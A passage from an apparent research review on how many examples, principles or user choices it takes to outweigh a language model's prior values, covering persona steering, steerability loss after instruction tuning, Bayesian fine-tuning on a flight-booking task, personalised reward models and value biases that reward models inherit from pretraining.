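The exponent makes the prior matter more than in the simple arithmetic above. For the workshop assistant, the first example doubles the odds of a norm, so γ = log 2, or about 0.69. The next table compares a learner that gives every example full weight with one with α = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration.

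| Prior probability of the norm | Examples needed if α = 0 | Examples needed if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 11 |
| 1% | 7 | 44 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 |

When α is 0.5, doubling the prior log-odds against the norm quadruples the number of examples needed. Evidence strength also matters more, since doubling γ cuts that number to a quarter.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to part of the data and predicted each model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas, and the correlation for crossover points was 0.97. The figures were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen, and 0.97 and 0.97 for Gemma. As the formula implies, the probability of the persona's answer hardly changed at first, rose steeply around the crossover and then levelled off. Someone who tried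 only the first few examples could easily conclude that they had no effect.

Steering moved the log-odds by about the same amount however many examples the prompt contained, as a change in the prior should. This no longer held when the researchers steered too strongly, and the answers drifted towards 50% even after long prompts.

The differences between personas also fit the distinction between prior and evidence. Narcissism took more examples than the others and responded less to steering, and Bigelow and colleagues suspect that its questions give a weaker signal of the trait. They also tested traits that the model considers more likely from the start, such as an interest in science or music. For these traits, the probability rose more sharply or levelled off sooner, as expected with a higher prior, although the formula fitted less well (0.87).

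A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, adopted the personas after only a few examples, and the formula again predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.98. That correlation does not show why the larger model needed fewer examples. The model may have given the personas a higher prior or drawn more evidence from each answer.

The high correlations show that the curve has the right shape, but they are weaker evidence that the network computes anything like a posterior. The researchers estimated b from the same behaviour that the formula describes, then predicted the effects of new steering strengths on familiar personas. They did not use a prior measured for one persona to forecast the crossover for another. The formula also describes averages over many prompts rather than single conversations, and it allows only two possibilities, the persona and its absence, whereas a user's real values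 are one of many possibilities.

The test questions also came from the same questionnaires as the examples. A model that answers a hundred questions like a nihilist and then answers the next one the same way has picked up a pattern of answers. This doesn't show whether it would also give nihilistic advice to someone choosing a career, which is closer to what "value" means.

### One statement instead of many answers

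Users who want a model to adopt certain values often describe them instead of giving examples. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) tested a method between the two, listing persona statements at the top of the prompt as principles for the model to follow. They took the statements from the same collection as Bigelow and colleagues, then asked six small models yes/no questions about other statements, covering 32 traits.

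Miehling and colleagues' index measures how far a model's answers move, where 1 is a move from one extreme to the other. A single principle moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.22 on average towards a trait and by 0.56 away from it. The weakest model, Granite-7B-Lab, moved by 0.05 and 0.16. Part of this asymmetry comes from the models' starting points, since a model that already gives agreeable answers 80% of the time can move only about 0.2 further in that direction. Miehling and colleagues conclude that models are also harder to move in some directions even when they have room to move.

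Adding principles usually increased the effect, but the curves flattened early, especially for the more advanced models. The researchers suggest that these models infer what the user wants from the first few statements, which makes the rest redundant. A hard prior could also flatten the curve, because further evidence would no longer change the model's answer, so a flat curve alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

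### Does post-training harden the prior?

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether post-training makes models less responsive to examples. They distinguish between using examples to bring out a skill and using them to steer a model against its prior. Only the second use requires in-context steerability.

The researchers collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, many of which record individual people's answers. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. To be fair to the instruction-tuned models, they tried three prompt formats for each and kept the best result.

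Accuracy on tasks with a fixed set of answers fell significantly after instruction tuning in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. On eight standard tests of skill, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2, so instruction tuning had not damaged the use of examples in general.

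Most of the damage appears in the models' confidence. One held-out task used the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on moral, religious and political attitudes. Each model received up to 21 of a person's answers and predicted the next. The table gives each model's accuracy and the probability it typically assigned to the person's actual answer, calculated from the reported loss. The last column shows the effect of Spectrum Tuning, the remedy Sorensen and colleagues propose.

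| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.1% correct, probability 22% | 40.4% correct, probability 1.7% | 42.6% correct, probability 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1% correct, probability 18% | 40.6% correct, probability 1.3% | 44.3% correct, probability 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6% correct, probability 21% | 39.4% correct, probability 17% | 41.7% correct, probability 24% |

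The instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models picked the right answer almost as often as their base models. But when they were wrong, they had assigned almost no probability to what the person said. Llama changed much less, so the effect depends on the post-training recipe.

Spectrum Tuning starts from the base model. Each training sequence contains an optional description of a task, followed by many outputs from one source in random order, such as one person's answers to questions. The model learns to predict every output but not the questions or the description. For the first output, it has only the description to use, so the best prediction spreads probability over everything that people might say. For each later output, the best prediction uses the earlier ones to infer whose answers these are. Training goes through the data only once, which makes the model less likely to memorise particular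 answers.

On tasks from sources outside the training data, the method restored steerability to the base model's level and sometimes above it. Its loss was lower than the base model's in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Its accuracy was mostly the same as the base model's, and its results on free text matched in 28 of 33 comparisons. However, the resulting models generally do worse than ordinary instruction-tuned ones on tests of general capability, and they often fail to follow precise instructions such as a limit of five words.

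Sorensen and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the loss of steerability. Instruction tuning may create priors so strong that examples cannot override them. It may train models too heavily on tasks with a single correct answer, or it may fit them too closely to particular benchmarks. The researchers do not decide between these explanations, and all three could be true.

Two variations on Spectrum tuning give some hints. In one, a model was trained in the Spectrum format on about 3,900 sequences, all from skill tasks, which have one correct answer. It did as well on multiple-choice tests of steerability as a model trained on the same number of sequences with varied human answers. Tasks with one correct answer therefore do not seem to harm steerability by themselves, at least when the training shows many examples together. The other variation applied Spectrum tuning to models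 that had already been instruction-tuned. Their multiple-choice loss fell from 2.62 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models to 1.08 times, which is below the base models' 1.19. Either instruction tuning had left most of the ability in place or the models could relearn it with little training.

Research on factual knowledge also suggests that instruction tuning changes how much weight models give a prompt more than it changes what they can do with it. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) examined what happens inside models when a prompt contradicts a fact they learned in pretraining. The same internal components handled the conflict before and after instruction tuning, but tuning made them give less weight to short, bare contradictions. Coherent false passages still changed the models' answers. If values work the same way, testing a model with a few terse examples could underestimate how much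 a fuller account of someone's outlook would change the values it expresses.

### What one-sided training removes

Comparing a base model with its finished assistant cannot show which part of post-training caused the change, because post-training mixes many objectives. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) isolated one objective. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each expressing one end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one end and tested them during training. They steered the models with an explicit instruction to follow a stated principle, so the results measure how models respond to descriptions rather than to examples.

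At the start, the models could follow either of two opposing principles on request. After a small part of the first pass through the demonstrations, they chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt named no principle. With more training, they also lost the ability to follow the opposite principle and picked the trained answer whichever principle the prompt stated. The loss extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training. It also appeared with preference training, and it was greater when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker.

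A model might fail to follow a principle because it no longer recognises which answer fits the principle, or because it recognises the answer but does not give it. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given view. Recognition declined almost in step with steerability, and it failed on most of the questions where steering failed.

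They then briefly trained the Llama models that had lost nearly all their steerability to match answers to views. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models still mostly defaulted to the side they had been trained to take. The prompts for the two tasks had similar wording, which may account for part of the recovery.

In the persona formula, one-sided training appears to lower b, the prior for the opposing view, and to weaken γ, because a principle is poor evidence for an answer if the model cannot tell which answer fits it. Recognition training seems to repair γ and leave b mostly unchanged. If so, a "hard prior" explains only part of the loss of steerability, and a developer could keep a firm default without giving up much steerability. The models also stayed steerable longer when they answered in their own words. Some versions that no longer chose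 the opposing option could still argue for it, so a test with fixed options may exaggerate the loss at first.

### Larger models and whole cultures

The persona formula comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, but with arguments and reading material instead of examples. After reading texts of up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of 51 political questions, GPT-5 on 13.5% and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 6.7%. The shifts were smaller when the models did their own web research, at 10.8% for Grok 4 and 1.7% for GPT-5.

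Debate had a stronger effect. After ten rounds against a model with the opposite view, GPT-5 changed its position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%, on questions that included moral dilemmas. When one model only tried to persuade the other, stated positions shifted in the first few rounds, while the choices models made with software tools kept changing as the conversation went on. A few rounds may therefore be enough to change the values a model expresses, but not to change its actions fully.

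The length of a text is evidently a poor measure of how strong it is as evidence. From a book by a conservative author, a model can learn a great deal about the author but little about how the user wants it to answer. A few dozen answered questions in the model's own voice are much shorter and show this far more directly.

Models also differ in how much a prompt can change the values they express. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared prompts that favoured government power with prompts that favoured individual rights. Gemma 3 27B responded strongly in English, Romanian and Chinese, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was resistant in some languages. Models of different sizes in the same family mostly behaved alike, which suggests that a family's training data and methods matter more here than model size.

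Steering a model towards a culture can change values other than the one targeted. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) used two broad dimensions from the World Values Survey and turned survey questions into practical dilemmas. They steered three open models towards four cultures, partly by naming a country in the prompt and partly by activation steering. Shifting a model along one dimension also shifted it along the other, in a pattern that resembled the correlations among human respondents. We would expect this if the models' priors contain typical combinations of values. Such priors help a model represent typical members of a culture but mislead it about members whose values combine in less typical ways.

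### From a culture to one person

Examples are most useful when no label describes a person well. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, used Spectrum Tuning and further training on each dataset to predict how individual raters would judge short texts. They compared prompts containing one of the person's ratings with prompts containing as many as would fit into 3,000 tokens. About 29 ratings reduced the error on judgments of sarcasm by 16%. About 16 ratings reduced the error on irony by only 5%, from 30.5% to 28.9%. Always guessing the most frequent label would have given an error of 31.6% on irony. Spectrum Tuning made a significant difference only for irony. Although the raters were judging tone rather than morality, these results show that a dozen or so examples may add little when people's verdicts are hard to predict.

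Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to values in *HugAgent*. They interviewed people about health care, surveillance cameras and zoning, put the answers in the prompt, and had models infer what the same person thought about related considerations, such as whether more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. When people answered again two weeks later, they were 85% consistent, and the best models came within 7 to 9 points of that. The models achieved most of that accuracy without the full interview, which added about 5 points at most, and there were too few data to establish even that gain.

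Li and colleagues also gave the models a person's answers on one topic and asked about another. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 74.7% to 58.6%. They conclude that the models match associations within a topic rather than reconstruct how the person thinks. Some of the drop could come from the people rather than the model, since people may not apply the same principles to zoning and surveillance. Still, a model that had inferred a value from the first topic should have been able to apply it to the second whenever the person did.

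## Can a model infer one person's preferences from a few choices?

People rarely describe their preferences to an assistant in full, but they reveal some of them whenever they pick one option over another. To use these choices, a model must infer which preferences would explain them and then apply those preferences to new options. If either step fails, its recommendations will mostly reflect what it assumes about people in general. Researchers can check both steps with simulated users, whose preferences they know. Real people are harder to predict, and so far a few of their choices have helped much less than a few choices from simulated users.

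### Booking flights for an unknown traveller

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) adapted the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues so that a model can learn a traveller's preferences only from their choices. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The simulated traveller then reveals which flight they prefer. For each feature, a traveller can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 excluding the traveller with no preference on any feature. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing gets 33% right.

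The benchmark for the models is a Bayesian assistant, a program that starts by treating all 624 possible travellers as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every traveller who would have chosen differently. No assistant can do better on average, so its accuracy shows how much the choices reveal.

| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
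| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

All the models in the table are instruction-tuned. The best of them, Llama 3 70B, needed five rounds to reach the accuracy the Bayesian assistant had after one. Gemma 2 9B did not improve, even when the researchers extended the game to 30 rounds, asked it to reason step by step or used its base model.

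Gemma had trouble both inferring the traveller's preferences and applying them. When Qiu and colleagues wrote the Bayesian assistant's estimate of the preferences into the prompt, Gemma's accuracy was still only 38%, so it often failed to apply preferences even when it was given them. When they asked Gemma to rate the traveller's preferences and calculated the best flight from its ratings, accuracy rose to 48%, so the ratings contained some information that Gemma did not use in its own recommendations.

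Gemma's accuracy also depended on its prior, which was that travellers mostly had no preferences, apart from a moderate one for fewer stops. After five rounds, its accuracy was about ten percentage points lower for each unit of distance between a traveller's preferences and this prior, on a scale from 0 to about 2.

The newest model in the test was GPT-4.1 Mini, from 2025, so the figures do not describe the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may well do better, as the protein task of Filbry and colleagues suggests, but in this test a model also has to work out for itself how strongly each choice supports each preference.

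### Why educated guesses teach better than correct answers

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 6,240 simulated games, ten for each traveller. In one version of the training data, the assistant always recommended the correct flight. In the other, it made the same recommendations as the Bayesian assistant, which was wrong about 40% of the time.

| Model | No training on the task | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses |
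|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Each cell shows accuracy after one round and after five. All three models learned more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from the correct answers, because a correct answer often depends on facts that the choices so far don't reveal. Suppose that after one round, 60 of the remaining travellers would choose flight A next and 40 would choose flight B. In training on correct answers, the same situation then has A as the target in 60 games and B in 40. The Bayesian assistant makes the same recommendation in all 100, because its guess depends only on the flights and choices so far. A model trained on its guesses can therefore learn the rule that leads from the evidence to the guess.

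In principle, a model would learn the same rule from enough correct answers, because the best prediction of the traveller's next choice is the Bayesian one. On this account, the guesses are just less noisy training data for that rule. This may not be the full explanation, since Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they fine-tuned on more games.

The researchers also tested two simpler explanations. Errors alone do not help. Gemma reached only 45% when 40% of the correct answers were replaced with random wrong ones. The teacher's prior is not the main reason either. The Bayesian assistant usually starts from an even prior, which matches the simulated travellers. When the researchers gave it Gemma's own skewed prior instead, the model it taught still reached 71%. With a prior that reversed Gemma's expectations, the model reached 66%, which is still better than training on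 correct answers.

After training on the guesses, Gemma no longer did worse with travellers whose preferences were far from its prior. It drew more evidence from each choice, which made it both more sample-efficient and less dependent on its prior. The training also helped with tasks it didn't cover. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% in a shopping task with real products.

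### What the training changed inside the model

A model that recommends the wrong flight may have inferred the traveller's preferences incorrectly, or inferred them correctly and failed to use them. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for both faults in the Gemma models from this experiment. On their test games, the model trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, and the model trained on correct answers agreed 69% of the time.

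To find out what the models had inferred, the researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered estimates of the traveller's preferences from the middle layers of both trained models, but not from the original Gemma. The estimates from the model trained on guesses were closer to the Bayesian assistant's.

Next, the researchers changed the estimates by blending the network's activity with the average pattern for travellers who, for example, strongly prefer low prices. A model that uses its estimate should change its recommendation when a different flight best fits the new preference, and otherwise keep it. The model trained on guesses did so 77% of the time, weighting both kinds of case equally. The model trained on correct answers did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

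Finally, they extracted each model's estimates and used the Bayesian assistant's formula to calculate the best flight from them. Agreement with the assistant rose from 84% to 86% for the model trained on guesses, and from 69% to 78% for the one trained on correct answers. Training on correct answers therefore produced poorer estimates and also left the model less able to use them.

This makes it harder to infer a model's prior from its behaviour. If a model's recommendations barely change in response to a user's choices, its prior may look too strong, when in fact the model has registered the choices but does not use them in its recommendations.

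### Learning shared features first

The flight experiments involve only four known features. Preferences between two chatbot answers could depend on far more, and a dozen comparisons from one person are too few to fit a whole network. Personalised reward models get around this by learning most of what they need from other users.

In the simplest version, developers first collect comparisons from many people and train a network that turns each response y into a short list of features, φ(y). The features have no names, but one might correspond roughly to frankness and another to length. Each user u also has a list of weights, w_u, with one weight per feature. A response's score for that user is the weighted sum w_u · φ(y), and

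P(user u prefers A to B) = σ(w_u · [φ(A) − φ(B)]).

Training adjusts the features and everyone's weights together until the observed choices are as probable as possible. When a new user arrives, the developers keep the features fixed and fit only that user's weights. They choose the w that maximises

Σ log σ(w · dᵢ) − Σ (wⱼ − μⱼ)² / (2vⱼ).

In the first sum, dᵢ is the difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses in comparison i, so this sum measures how well the weights explain the user's choices. The second sum is the prior, which penalises weights that differ from the population's average weights μⱼ, more heavily where the population's variance vⱼ is small.

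A case with one feature shows how the two parts compete. Suppose the average user dislikes frankness, with a weight of −m, and the variance is v. A new user chooses the franker of two replies n times in a row, and the replies always differ in frankness by d. The slope of the objective is

n·d·σ(−w·d) − (w + m)/v.

At w = 0, where the estimate changes from disliking to liking frankness, the slope is nd/2 − m/v. The estimate therefore becomes positive only when

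n > 2m/(v·d).

If m, v and d are all 1, three frank choices are enough. If the population's tastes vary less, with v = 0.25, it takes nine.

The features are a more rigid prior. If no learned feature distinguishes gentle irony from sarcasm, no set of weights can express a preference for one over the other, and more comparisons will not help.

Other versions build in the population's tastes differently:

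- Low-rank models, such as LoRe, describe each user's reward as a weighted combination of a few shared reward functions. In some versions the weights must be positive and add up to 1, so every user is a blend of a few learned types.
- Latent-variable models, such as VPL, use a network that reads the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a short code for that user. The shared reward model takes the code as an extra input.
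- Meta-learned models, such as MRM, search for starting weights from which a few training steps suit almost any user. Those starting weights act as the prior.

### What a dozen comparisons achieve with real people

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested all three kinds of model on people whose data was not used in training. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two responses a new user preferred. The first two columns of results come from *PerSPL*, and the last two from *EpiPersona*'s tests with Llama-3.1-8B. In *PerSPL*'s Chatbot Arena test, each new user supplied 12 comparisons.

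| Reward model | Reddit summaries | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | Chatbot Arena, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 64.3% | 78.1% | 57.1% | 54.1% |
| Low-rank (LoRe) | 68.4% | 78.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Latent-variable (VPL) | 56.9% | 61.9% | 58.2% | 54.9% |
| Meta-learned (MRM) | 69.8% | 77.2% | 57.1% | 56.7% |
| The paper's own method | 70.1% | 81.0% | 58.5% | 57.5% |

Personalisation helped with summaries but did little for chatbot answers. PRISM is the most relevant of these datasets to values, because it records how 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers in conversations that were often about values and controversies. On PRISM, no personalised model was clearly better than the one that treated everyone alike, given margins of error of almost two points. VPL's low scores in the first two columns are hard to interpret, because it ran on the much smaller GPT-2.

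The two studies report very different accuracy on Chatbot Arena, probably because they started from different networks. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the general reward model Skywork V2 already predicted 76.9% of new users' choices with no information about them, so most of the accuracy came from knowledge of what people generally like. On the Reddit summaries, raising the number of comparisons from each training user from 100 to 150 changed accuracy on new users by less than one point for every method in the table.

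PerSPL, Xu and colleagues' method, supplements a few comparisons with responses that nobody has judged. It predicts whether the user would like each response, keeps the confident predictions, and trains on them as if they were the user's own judgments. These predictions contain no new evidence about the user. They can help the model make better use of the comparisons it has, but they could also reinforce an early mistake.

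Comparisons can show which of two answers a user prefers, but not whether either is good. Adding 100 points to the scores of both answers to the same prompt, for example, doesn't change the predicted choice between them. PerSPL also has to resolve this ambiguity to judge single responses, so Xu and colleagues add an inductive bias by training the model to keep the average score of each pair close to zero.

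Inferring preferences from a few choices is difficult partly because a choice reflects the occasion as well as the person. Someone who usually likes detail may want a one-line answer today. Zhang and colleagues compared EpiPersona with two methods that summarise a user's preferences in words. When new conversations had little in common with the user's earlier ones, the accuracy of those two methods fell by 18 and 14 points, while EpiPersona's fell by only 4. The text summaries were evidently tied to particular topics, as with the models in *HugAgent* that could not carry a person's reasoning from one topic to another.

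If tastes are stable, however, choices become much more useful. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 115,000 comparisons on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, to estimate how tastes vary. It then simulates a platform that has answers from ten models to every prompt and picks one for the user. The platform starts with the estimated distribution of tastes as its prior and updates it by Bayes' rule after each comparison.

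A platform that serves the average taste beats a fixed choice of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model, in 53% of cases. A platform with full knowledge of the user's tastes would win 65%. Ten comparisons close 29% of the gap in user benefit between these two platforms, and 40 close 58%, so the first ten help about as much as the next thirty. The shrinkage formula gives a similar curve. If ten comparisons give the data a weight of 29%, k is about 24, and 40 comparisons should give it a weight of 62%.

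These results come from favourable conditions, because the simulated users are drawn from the same distribution as the prior and their tastes never change. Fradkin and colleagues point out that their data cannot separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's wishes. If much of the variation comes from such changes, a user's history will be less useful for predicting what they want. The tastes also concern features such as length, links and emoji, so they are preferences in the narrow sense rather than values.

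### Asking better questions

A system that can choose its questions can ask for informative choices instead of waiting for them. In the formula n > 2m/(v·d), doubling the difference d between two replies halves the number of choices needed to overturn the prior. A good question also isolates one feature. If two flights differ only in price, the traveller's choice is clear evidence of how they weigh price, whereas a choice between flights that differ in every respect has many possible explanations.

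Qiu and colleagues tested this by varying how much each set of flights could reveal about a person's preferences. With highly informative sets, the Bayesian assistant was almost perfect after five rounds. The original Gemma did no better with informative sets than with uninformative ones, so asking better questions does not help a model that cannot use the answers. Both fine-tuned versions benefited from informative sets, especially the one trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses.

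In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) asked people questions selected by their method, UserAlign. It starts with a fixed pool of responses and the weight vectors that could describe the user. In each round, the user compares the response that looks best so far with the one that could beat it by the most if the user's weights were different. The answer rules out the weights that disagree with it. Since each answer can at best halve the possibilities, finding the favourite among 20 responses takes at least five comparisons in the worst case.

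The study recruited 960 participants, some of whom played a described character while others followed their own tastes. At the end, participants compared the selected response with the model's default answer. The table shows how often those who followed their own tastes preferred the selected response.

| Task | Comparisons | Chosen questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice, 20 responses | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
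| Food advice, 20 responses | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Generated images, 40 responses | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Generated images, 40 responses | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

A response picked at random from the pool won only 42% to 44% of the time. For food, five chosen questions did slightly better than ten random ones. But the standard errors are three to four points, so the advantage for images could easily be chance. UserAlign has no information about other users, so it achieved these results without a population prior.

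UserAlign is fast partly because it assumes every answer is free of error. This is risky because a single careless click can rule out the user's true taste. Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption for short sessions on one task, in which people usually know what they want.

A system can also waste questions by asking about something the user has already settled. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who will accept less readable code only if it is much more accurate. A model's prediction of which of two programs this person prefers may be uncertain even though earlier choices imply the answer. The paper's method scores responses on dimensions such as correctness and uses past choices to infer which trade-offs the person accepts. It then skips responses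 that are clearly worse by this standard and asks about pairs for which the earlier choices support different answers. Under the paper's assumptions, the share of wasted questions falls towards zero.

Choosing comparisons to learn more about a person's preferences does not always help much. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) built a tutoring system that shows a student answers in two of six teaching styles and learns from the student's choice. The students were language models playing written characters, and each asked 24 questions. The system may show a less promising pair if the student's choice would help it select better answers later. This reduced the loss by only 0.5% compared with always showing the two most promising styles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

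### What a population prior costs unusual users

On many features, a system that relies on a population prior is wrong about a large share of users until it learns their individual preferences. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the average user slightly prefers answers with tables, but 42% of users prefer answers without them, and 46% dislike emoji.

Such a prior can still be very useful as a starting point with typical people. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people about their tastes in flights and had them choose between real sets of options. Most wanted cheap flights. The original Gemma was right about 60% of the time for simulated travellers with these reported tastes, compared with 37% across all 624 simulated travellers. When the researchers judged the models by the participants' stated preferences, the original Gemma did best before it had seen any choices, but its accuracy fell over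 later rounds. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses improved and overtook it.

Puech and colleagues' tutoring system, which learns its prior from earlier students, shows which features of a population prior matter. The researchers compared three ways of starting with a new student and scored each by how much it reduced the avoidable loss from showing random pairs of styles, where 0 is no better than random and 100 is perfect.

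| How the system starts with a new student | Eight new characters | Students with mixed traits | Mixed traits plus quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns each student from scratch | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Assumes students cluster around one average (HierTS) | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Learns several groups and how much students vary | 48 | 44 | 46 |

With the eight new characters, a prior centred on the average student did worse than using no information about other students. Puech and colleagues suggest that it pulled students towards an average that suited them poorly. The richer prior did best in all three groups. Replacing it with a single tight group raised the loss by 9% to 30%, so its advantage came mainly from representing how widely students differ.

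The richer prior also allows for students unlike any before them. After n students, it assigns this possibility a probability of at least 20/(20 + n), which is about 5% after 350 students. The system also uses what it learned from earlier students only if doing so has predicted completed students' choices better than learning from scratch. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, the population prior raised the loss by 13% without this check and had almost no effect with it. But the check measures average performance, so if the prior works for most students, the system will keep using it on the few whom it misleads. Puech and colleagues note that the benefits varied between characters.

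Stereotypes make the same problem worse. A system that uses a label such as a user's country or profession replaces the prior for the whole population with a narrower one for a group. Suppose the average weight on frankness is −0.5 in the population, with a variance of 1, but −1 in one country, with a variance of 0.5. With d = 1, someone from that country who likes frank replies needs two frank choices to change the sign of the estimate if the system ignores the country, and five if it uses the country. This delay occurs even when the group figures are accurate. False figures also harm typical members of the group.

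Leaving out the label may not solve the problem, because a model can infer much the same information from a person's choices. Zhang and colleagues warn that the user profiles learned by EpiPersona could encode political beliefs, health conditions or economic status that nobody disclosed. Simulated users can also hide the problem. Puech and colleagues acknowledge that a language model playing a student may associate the student's background with a particular teaching style. A tutor that makes the same association would score well on the benchmark even if the association doesn't hold for real students.

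One reply is that every system needs a prior. Even the tutor that learned each student from scratch had one, which treated every direction of taste as equally likely. It served most students worse than the richer population prior did. A better prior can therefore reduce the disadvantage to unusual users, and so can a model that learns more from each choice. Gemma no longer did worse with unusual travellers after it was trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses, although nobody had taught it which travellers to expect.

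Users can also override the prior by saying what they want. Fradkin and colleagues turned simulated users' strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By their estimates, the intended user would prefer the resulting answer to an ordinary one 68% of the time, while the average user would be almost indifferent. But in the flight study, participants' choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, although the researchers had asked them to be consistent.

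## How much feedback does it take to outweigh the values a model starts with?

A system that serves one person may have only a dozen of their choices to learn from. Developers who train an assistant for everyone can collect a hundred thousand comparisons or more, but even these may not outweigh the prior, because most of them concern the quality of an answer and reveal little about values. The amount of feedback a developer needs therefore depends heavily on what the feedback is about.

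### Reward models that prefer love or freedom

A reward model should represent what annotators prefer, but developers usually make one by training a finished language model to output scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language model's own values remain after this training. They compared ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3.

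The researchers used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because the answers are so short, they could record a score for every token in a model's vocabulary, so the results do not depend on which answers a model happens to generate. In an earlier study, the group had noticed that two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their highest scores to different words. The Gemma-based model favoured variants of "Love", and the Llama-based one favoured variants of "Freedom".

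To measure this difference, Christian and colleagues used word lists from psychology for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals (such as "success" and "capability"), and communion covers relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). They phrased the question in 54 ways, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For "the best thing", the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. For "the worst thing", the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply favoured certain words would rank them higher in both cases.

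The Gemma-based and Llama-based models differ in emphasis. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. Those of the Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so love and friendship ranked highly there too.

The researchers also tested words from five moral categories. Authority and fairness words ranked higher with Llama, and care, loyalty and sanctity words ranked higher with Gemma. When the question was about "the worst thing" instead of the best, only the care ranking clearly reversed. Authority, loyalty and sanctity words ranked higher with the same family for both questions, so those results may have little to do with values.

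### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If the reward models inherited these preferences, the language models they started from should show them too. Christian and colleagues checked how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer with the same nouns, and found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

They also looked for the largest differences between the two families without choosing the words in advance. The formula for penalised training helps here, because it can run backwards: the ratio of two models' probabilities shows which reward would turn one model into the other. The raw ratio is misleading for junk tokens, however. A token with a probability of one in a billion in one model and one in a million in the other has a huge ratio, although neither model would ever use it as an answer. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by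 the average probability:

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. The junk token now scores almost zero, while a word that rises from 20% to 40% scores about 0.2. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and this score recovered all ten.

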